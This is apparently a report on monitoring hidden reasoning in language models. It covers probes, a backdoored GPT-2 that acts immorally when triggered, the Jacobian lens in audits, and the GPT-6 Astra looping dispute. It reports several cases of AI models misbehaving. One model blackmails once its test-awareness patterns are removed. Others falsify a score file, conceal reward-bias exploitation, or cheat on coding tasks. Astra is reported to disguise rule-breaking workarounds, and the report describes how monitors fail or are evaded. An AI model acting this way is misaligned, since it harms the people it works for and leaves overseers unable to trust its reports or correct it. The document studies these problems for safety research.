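| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoded vectors and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Hidden states | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Probes on the answer tokens were the most consistent monitors. On GSM8K they scored at least 0.90 for every model, whether it had reasoned in words, in vectors or not at all. Reliance on the hint was therefore still detectable without a written trace. But probes need full access to the model, and these responded mostly to the answer token itself. Overseers can use them to hold back an answer, but the signal comes too late to interrupt the reasoning.

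### When written steps help

On GSM8K, the explicit-CoT model's reliance was often detectable because its answer contradicted its written steps. In one case, the last step came to 80, but the model answered 60. Such contradictions appeared in 79% of cases with reliance and 4% of cases without it. Even Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model with no special training for judging the traces, scored about 0.88.

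On ECQA, the written reasons failed to mention the chosen option in only 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint, compared with 7% of cases where it did not. Everyday questions usually allow a plausible argument for the hinted option. To check that the text monitor was detecting contradictions, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the cases with reliance with reasoning from other, randomly chosen questions. The monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

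Decoding the vectors made up for most of the missing text in mathematics, raising the text monitor's score from 0.81 to 0.89 for both latent models. Decoding didn't help on ECQA. The decoder from SIM-CoT's training was less useful than the logit lens on GSM8K, where the monitor scored 0.83 with it. On ECQA, its output was nearly the same for every question. It produced "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" for both a question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve and one about where to buy fish. The vectors may have contained little to decode, since earlier work found that models can answer such questions equally well without them.

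The monitors for the latent models also transferred badly from ECQA to SIQA, even though the models and the type of hint stayed the same and only the subject of the questions changed. SIM-CoT's probe fell to 0.53, below the 0.63 of a simple rule that flags every answer matching the hint.

Some of the high scores may come from judging how hard the question is rather than detecting the hint's influence. Because the hint is always correct, a model that relies on it would have got the question wrong by itself. Once a model follows nearly every hint, the monitor can do well by guessing which questions are too hard for the model. That would explain how a monitor could score 0.87 on GSM8K given only the question and the no-CoT model's answer. Training a monitor on the questions alone would show how much of each score comes from difficulty, but Ferreira and colleagues didn't do this.

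The paper concludes that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more than whether the reasoning is written or hidden. The table supports this for one small model and one kind of hint. It doesn't cover long reasoning, where a readable trace might give the monitor much more information than three equations do.

### A planted bad intention

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) looked for something closer to harmful intent. The experiment used 12,000 short stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral way to act. GPT-4o wrote five steps of reasoning for each. Ramjee trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on these steps, using Coconut's curriculum.

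Two special markers in the prompt, T and O, determined what the model learned to do:

| Markers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| O | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

With T alone, the model acts almost as well as it does without markers, but adding O usually makes it act immorally. Ramjee calls this state "armed" and treats it as hidden misaligned reasoning. With this definition, researchers know the right answer without having to interpret any vectors.

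Ramjee trained a separate probe for each of six continuous thoughts to distinguish prompts with T and O from prompts with only O, where the model's actions differ. The probes were then tested on distinguishing prompts with T from prompts with no marker, where the actions look alike. Accuracy fell steadily from 89.4% for the first thought (AUROC 0.951) to 58.3% for the sixth; guessing gives 50%. Ramjee suggests that the model plans something harmful in its early thoughts and suppresses it in later ones, so monitors should focus on the early thoughts.

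A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned only to detect T, since in both comparisons the cases it should flag contain T and the others don't. Information about a marker in the prompt could fade over six thoughts just as a plan could. Ramjee's choice of training pair prevents the probe from relying on O, but not on T. A useful control would be a third marker that has no effect on the model's reasoning or actions. If a probe could detect that marker equally well, high accuracy wouldn't be evidence of harmful intent.

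The experiment also doesn't show that the immoral actions come from the continuous thoughts. The model can still read both markers when it writes its answer, so the markers may influence the answer directly rather than through the thoughts. Swapping thoughts between prompts, as Liang and Pan did with arithmetic, would test this.

Even if the probe does detect intent, an accuracy of 89.4% would be too low to be useful for monitoring rare problems. Suppose one answer in 1,000 involves hidden misaligned reasoning and the probe is equally accurate on good and bad answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it would catch about 89 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 10,600 good ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers would actually involve misaligned reasoning.

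### Reading unspoken words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, converts any hidden state into a ranked list of words, so unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples of the target behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it on Anthropic's production models.

The logit lens fails if a middle layer represents things differently from the last one. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and "spider" is (1, 0) in a middle layer but (0, 1) in the last. The logit lens would read (1, 0) as some other word. The J-lens first converts it to (0, 1), using a matrix that describes how small changes in layer *l* typically affect the last layer:

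*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

The average covers 1,000 prompts, and it includes effects on later positions in the text as well as the current one. The J-lens then scores every word in the vocabulary with

softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

where norm rescales the vector and *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to pick tokens. The result shows which words the hidden state tends to make the model produce, now or later. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse it as an average forecast of the model's future output, made up of near-term predictions and a small number of concepts.

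The words that appear in the J-lens can reflect something the model uses. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens along the way. When researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. For *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

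### The J-lens in safety audits

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for words related to being tested. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. Its suspicion that it was being tested was therefore one reason it hadn't attempted blackmail, but not the only one.

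Without this change, Sonnet wrote in 71% of runs that the scenario was a test, so a reader of its trace would usually have learned the same thing. The J-lens also supplied only part of the evidence in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file of scores, and the J-lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. A monitor could have seen the edit without the J-lens, but the word is additional evidence that the model represented the edit as dishonest.

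The strongest evidence for the J-lens comes from a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. The J-lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words for this model even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. The two words never appeared for a comparison model, and the logit lens found neither of them in the model trained to exploit biases.

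Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the model's responses to ordinary coding requests. The same words had appeared earlier, when the model had trained on documents about cheating but had not yet learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The J-lens may therefore pick up topics from a model's training documents as well as what the model intends to do.

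Gurnee and colleagues also built a simple score for whether Opus 4.6 recognizes that it is being tested. The score compares the probabilities of the words "fictional" and "simulation" with those of 100 unrelated words. It had an AUROC of 0.853 against labels from natural-language autoencoders, another interpretability tool, which describes hidden states in sentences. Either tool could be wrong, so this figure measures only how well they agree. Only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude, so the score can't reliably separate tests from real use.

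### Problems nobody has thought to look for

Although the J-lens needs no labels, people still have to decide which words matter. Gurnee and colleagues chose words related to deception for a model they already knew was deceptive. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) partly avoids this problem by taking its list of test words and range of layers from Gurnee and colleagues instead of choosing them to fit its own labels.

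Automated auditors could look through the words without a fixed list. Gurnee and colleagues had one such auditor use the J-lens to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. It did about as well as an auditor with natural-language autoencoders on four transcripts, but worse on the other two. In one of those two, the model answered a request for an odd number with 42 because a stated rule rewarded even numbers. The J-lens auditor scored 4.5 out of 10 on that transcript, and the other auditor scored 10. The correct answers came from earlier work with the autoencoders, which favours the auditor that used them. The auditors also knew which claims to check, so the test doesn't measure whether they would have noticed an unexpected problem.

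Some reasoning may not show up in the J-lens. The tool gives one word at a time, so it can miss a plan that has no one-word name or fail to show how several ideas fit together. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the patterns the J-lens reads. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those patterns while a model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that heavily reinforced misbehaviour might become automatic in the same way, and they don't claim the J-lens is sufficient for monitoring.

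Developers can also change what the J-lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on its principles when interrupted during a task. In tests without these interruptions, the model wrote no reflection, but words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-lens. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test where it had to report on fabricated software bugs. Removing the patterns for 176 related words raised the score to 0.22. The model had internalized written text in a way that improved its behaviour, and the J-lens showed part of the change.

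Other training could make monitoring harder. If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. Ferreira and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen with written traces and that probes on hidden states are vulnerable too. Neither they nor Ramjee trained their own models against the monitors.

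## The case of GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over looped reasoning

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, two days after a news report that the model used looped layers. A dispute over hidden reasoning followed, partly about how Astra works, which OpenAI hasn't fully disclosed, and partly about whether any developer should build such models.

### The report and the reply

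On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looped layers, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. The person said the technique improved Astra's performance but would leave less of the reasoning in its written trace. The Information added that this wasn't necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself. The larger worry was what would happen if developers took the technique further. Commentators called the feared result "neuralese", meaning reasoning in a model's own vectors that people can't read.

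Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which dates from 2023. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, points out that Pachocki didn't deny the use of recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the post. Pachocki also said that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. A week later, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still described the claims about Astra's architecture as rumours.

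The claim that GPT-6 Astra uses looped reasoning comes from one anonymous source, whom OpenAI hasn't contradicted. OpenAI says the depth is limited but hasn't published figures to support this.

### What a factor of two allows

OpenAI didn't publish the number of layers when it released GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that modern frontier models have around 100, so we use 100 as a round figure for GPT-4. We also assume that each layer can carry out one step that depends on the previous step.

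At the limit of Pachocki's claim, Astra could then take 200 steps before writing anything down. A developer could reach that depth by running all 100 layers twice, or the middle 50 layers three times and the other 50 once. The table shows how many intermediate results a model would have to write before answering.

| Design | Steps per pass | Results written, 1,000-step problem | Results written, 10,000-step problem |
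|---|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, run once | 100 | 9 | 99 |
| Twice that depth | 200 | 4 | 49 |
| 100 layers, run ten times | 1,000 | 0 | 9 |
| As many loops as the problem needs | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |

Doubling a model's depth roughly halves the written reasoning that a monitor can read, but the amount still grows with the length of the problem. With unlimited looping, it doesn't have to grow.

The table applies to problems without shortcuts. Doubling the number of layers makes a much bigger difference when a model can double the length of its jumps at every layer, as in the example of the numbered boxes. It would then roughly square the number of links the model can follow.

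Pachocki's comparison also leaves out Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would fit his description, yet Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. He also didn't explain how he measured depth. If Astra's loops share cached results as MBaert described, a depth figure for a single token would exclude any hidden computation that continues from one token to the next.

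### What the tests found

OpenAI published two documents with the release on 3 September. In the *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details, including results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

Astra could still do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text. It improved even on tasks that require answering immediately with a number, where a model can't work through the problem in its answer or in calls to other software. OpenAI has no current plans to offer users this setting, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

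AISI tested the same ability on competition mathematics. It estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon at about half an hour of human solving time, 8.6 times Sol's. AISI warns that the estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

Both organizations also measured controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its own trace, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. A model that can shape its trace on request may also be able to keep something out of it, so low scores are better for monitoring.

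| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT time horizon, mathematics (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Controllability, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (AISI) | 48% | 93% |

Longer traces are harder for a model to control, so a controllability score means little without the trace length. This makes OpenAI's and AISI's scores hard to compare, but both show a large rise in controllability.

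OpenAI measured monitorability more directly with the evaluations from its 2025 study. For most trace lengths, monitors that read only the trace did worse with Astra than with Sol. Monitors that read only actions and answers did better with Astra, partly because it more often acknowledged an influence in its final answer, and in one test because it was worse at hiding what it had done. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

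Most of the decline came from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap mostly closed, but not on every test. In one test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the traces gave reasons that appeared independent of that opinion. Bürger and colleagues saw similar omissions in thyroid diagnoses.

Astra's wording was also sometimes less revealing. In coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a rule, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around the rule. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment. AISI found that Astra's reasoning was compressed and contained more unclear phrases, but was generally understandable.

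Astra evaded monitoring more often than Sol when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could disguise its reasoning on tasks where it needs to write that reasoning out.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also monitors actions as well as traces, and expects the actions alone to reveal many kinds of severe harm. Actions are less revealing when misbehaviour is subtle, because deliberately poor work can look like an honest mistake, and monitors often need the trace to tell them apart. If monitors learn less from Astra's traces, part of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour they missed.

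Regardless of looping, people outside OpenAI have limited access to the trace. They normally see summaries of it, and AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

### Looping or general ability

Looping could explain these results by letting Astra compute in one pass what Sol had to write down. Alternatively, better training could have made each layer more useful, with looping adding little. Both explanations could be partly right, since looping is also a way to do more in one pass.

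OpenAI favours general ability as the explanation. It writes in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in controllability, but that statement doesn't cover the shorter traces or the longer no-CoT time horizon. Tomek Korbak, lead author on the 2025 position paper on monitorability and at that time an OpenAI researcher, made a broader claim in a post. He attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture or to training that directly rewards or penalizes the trace.

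The controllability scores give OpenAI's view some support, because they were already rising before Astra. GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, scored 1.7%. Growth from a score near zero looks small in percentage points, so odds give a fairer comparison. The odds that a model followed the instruction rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. That looks more like a continuing trend than a break at Astra. The comparison covers only three models, though, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the architecture of the earlier two.

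Other evidence suggests that something more specific changed. OpenAI reports that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened in the same way with earlier models, and that it was still investigating why. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Astra's general ability would have predicted a no-CoT time horizon of five to nine minutes. If he is right, the measured value is three to six times what general ability would predict. His range is an informed guess, and contamination could account for some of the excess. He also suggests possible causes other than looping, such as training text that describes how laboratories monitor chains of thought.

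How much looping might contribute to Astra's no-CoT time horizon depends heavily on how much deeper Astra is than Sol, which OpenAI hasn't published. In Thinking Machines' looped research model, going from one loop to three multiplied the no-CoT time horizon by 2.3. If that model has the same layout as Inkling 2 Mini, the change doubled its depth. If Astra follows the same pattern and is twice as deep as Sol, looping would explain a factor of 2.3 and leave a factor of 3.7 for everything else. If Astra is four times as deep, looping would explain a factor of about 5.3 and leave only 1.6. These estimates are rough, because a small model tested on different problems is a poor guide to Astra.

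In November, OpenAI gave architecture a larger role. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, and so does lower *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gave the correct tokens in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

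perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) · Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

The study links controllability to other causes, namely reinforcement learning and training on model-written text, which is consistent with OpenAI's denial in September. But OpenAI had also found that controllability rises together with no-CoT ability. If no-CoT ability helps to cause controllability, looping could raise controllability indirectly. The correlation doesn't show whether this happens, because larger and better-trained models would probably improve at both.

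OpenAI could separate the explanations with a controlled experiment that trains four models, two on Sol's data and two on Astra's, with looping in one model of each pair. If the model with Astra's training but no looping had a no-CoT time horizon of 15 minutes, training would have multiplied Sol's 3.6 minutes by about 4.2, and looping would have multiplied the result by about 2.1 to reach Astra's 30.9 minutes. OpenAI could run the experiment on smaller models and check whether the effect of looping grows with size.

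Another useful test would compare looped and ordinary models with the same perplexity. If the looped ones were still better at answering directly, looping would be helping hidden reasoning more than it helps prediction in general. Measuring monitorability at equal trace lengths would show whether looping only shortens traces or also makes the remaining text less informative. Thinking Machines saw traces shorten as it added loops, so at least the first effect is plausible.

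GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, had a controllability of only 23.2%, even though OpenAI used the same types of data and training for it as for Astra. These therefore can't explain Astra's score by themselves. Sol is also less capable than Astra, and OpenAI doesn't state whether Sol uses looping, so either capability or looping could account for the difference.

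Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes a test that doesn't require retraining a frontier model. Developers would measure each model's ability with and without written steps on a common scale, then work out how fast the two have historically risen together. A new design would stand out from that trend if it raised ability without written steps much faster than overall ability.

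### The case against a first step

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if true, the report "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had read only the news story at that point, and he acknowledged that the looping seemed limited and that Astra would still rely on written reasoning. He worried mainly that OpenAI would keep adding opaque reasoning until the model hardly needed words.

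As support, Greenblatt cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt helped investigate the incident and said that the investigators had depended heavily on the agents' written reasoning. If the agents had reasoned in vectors, the investigators would have had a record of what the agents did but little to explain why.

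Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, also argued that once a company has a working looped architecture, it can add far more loops, which could destroy monitorability altogether. No obvious technical boundary separates two loops from four, or four from eight. A rule against any looping is easier for companies to agree on and for outsiders to police than a rule against too much looping.

Experiments with looped models suggest that raising the number of loops takes more than changing a setting. Ouro got worse when it ran more loops than it had trained with. But Huginn's developers eventually trained it with many more loops than Ouro had trained with, so the difficulty may slow developers down without stopping them.

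Mowshowitz thinks competition will push them to continue. If more depth gives better results, a company that limits its depth falls behind those that don't, while everyone shares the benefit of readable reasoning. Each company therefore has a reason to give up more monitorability than would be good for all of them. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* reports his view that preventing such a race may require legislation. It also repeats, at third hand, The Information's report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique.

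Other companies already use looping in products such as GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini. Neither product comes close to replacing written reasoning, but both show that developers see a commercial reason to use loops, as Mowshowitz's argument assumes.

### The case for bounded use

Pachocki's strongest argument is that models have always varied in depth and that Astra's depth is still modest. GPT-3 has eight times as many layers as GPT-2 Small, and each extra layer allows more hidden computation. If it is acceptable to double a model's depth by adding layers, it is hard to see why reusing layers to get the same depth should be much worse for monitoring. On this view, developers should limit total depth, whether it comes from adding layers or reusing them.

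The limit also matters for the most dangerous kinds of plan. If a plan takes thousands of dependent steps, a model with twice GPT-4's depth still has to write out most of them in some form. A modest increase in depth therefore threatens the monitoring of short acts of misbehaviour more than the monitoring of long plans.

Several critics softened their views after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which had warned of neuralese in a published scenario, called it great news that the increase in depth seemed minor, but urged companies to go no further. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but saw a serious risk of a slide towards many loops. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether OpenAI and its competitors will keep to a limit.

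Pachocki also feared a race, but he thought the reporting itself might start one. If rivals wrongly believed that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, they might abandon it too. He also argued that monitorability was falling for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, they are getting better at managing their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning. If he is right, banning looping wouldn't be enough to preserve monitoring. But a ban could still slow the loss, so his point is a weak argument for using more loops.

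### Whether to depend on traces at all

Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, rejected an assumption that Pachocki shares with his critics, calling the interpretability of traces "so fragile as to be an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety". He wrote that efforts to protect it had been worthwhile, but that a safety strategy built on it would eventually fail. He wanted developers to put much more work into other ways of making models understandable, and thought it a mistake for the whole industry to organize itself around such a fragile technique.

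The evidence from Astra partly supports him. If monitorability can fall this much between two successive models, for reasons their developer can't fully explain, a company that relies on traces may lose its main safeguard with little warning.

Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. Researchers can also measure how well monitoring works and adjust how much they rely on it. Achiam's forecast and Shavit's reply are compatible, because Achiam was mainly writing about the long term and Shavit about the years before then. But the two men disagree about whether companies should adopt readable reasoning as a common rule in the meantime.

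That depends largely on how soon another method could replace monitoring traces. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internals would outperform monitors that read traces. Greenblatt doubted this and pointed out that such monitors could also outperform trace monitors because traces had become useless. The probes and the J-lens described in the previous section can find some hidden influences, but their developers haven't shown that they can replace traces in general use.

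### Proposals for reporting

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues recommended that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI followed part of this advice with Astra by testing monitorability and publishing unfavourable results. It hasn't published whether Astra uses looping, or how it weighed looping against the possible loss of monitorability.

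Constantin also connects the case with the model reports that developers prepare for the European Union's AI Office under the code of practice for general-purpose AI. These reports could contain architectural details that a company doesn't want competitors to see. The office could then check a claim such as Pachocki's, but outside researchers would learn the result only if someone published it.

Redwood's proposal, from 10 September, is the most detailed. Redwood Research asks companies for three things:

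1. Regular reports on how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, with outside verification. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without passing through readable text, as the basic measure.
2. Regular evidence about how monitorable their models are, which independent experts would review and supplement with their own tests. Redwood gives every six months as an example.
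3. A published policy that explains which architectures the company considers risky, what evidence would show that one is safe enough, and how it trades performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier. Redwood includes prototypes partly because a company can abandon an architecture more easily before it has built a product around it.

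Outside verifiers could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, and employees would also have a confidential way to report false claims. To keep its design secret, a company could report its model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. Pachocki's post made a similar comparison with GPT-4, but GPT-4 is a poor reference because outsiders can't calculate its depth, whereas they can for an open model such as Gemma 3.

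Redwood Research notes that AI agents could exchange information by sharing cached vectors, which might hide a lot of communication while adding little depth. Because disclosing depth alone wouldn't reveal this, Redwood also wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate or store memories in vectors. These disclosures would require companies to reveal some intellectual property, but Redwood considers this justified by the public interest.

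On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for outside review with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these organizations can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims, including that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to work against its developers.

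That claim is close to the centre of the Astra dispute, although none of the four is directly about architecture or depth. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

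### Proposals for limits

Reporting wouldn't stop a company from adding more loops. OpenAI says that it won't accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It hasn't specified the limit, so nobody else can tell when a model has crossed it. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues from a legal perspective that gains in capability mustn't reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI.

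In November, Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, companies would agree not to pass certain thresholds, partly defined by perplexity, until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki didn't suggest an initial threshold or a starting date.

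Perplexity has an advantage as a measure because OpenAI found that it predicts how well models reason without written steps. A limit on perplexity would also apply to ordinary models that become harder to monitor without looping, which Redwood's depth reports could miss. But if some architectural changes also improve hidden reasoning, as OpenAI reports, two models with the same perplexity could differ in how much hidden reasoning they can do. Pachocki allows for "other measurements", and depth or the ability to reason without written steps would be natural choices.

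Companies would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity, because it depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. In the example above, three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 gave a perplexity of 4. A model that treated the same text as a single token with a probability of 1/64 would have a perplexity of 64, although it predicted the text equally well. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this effect of tokenization.

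A shared limit could also conflict with competition law. Plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed in September, provides for regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this provision could work as the antitrust waiver that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for, but no court has yet ruled that it does.
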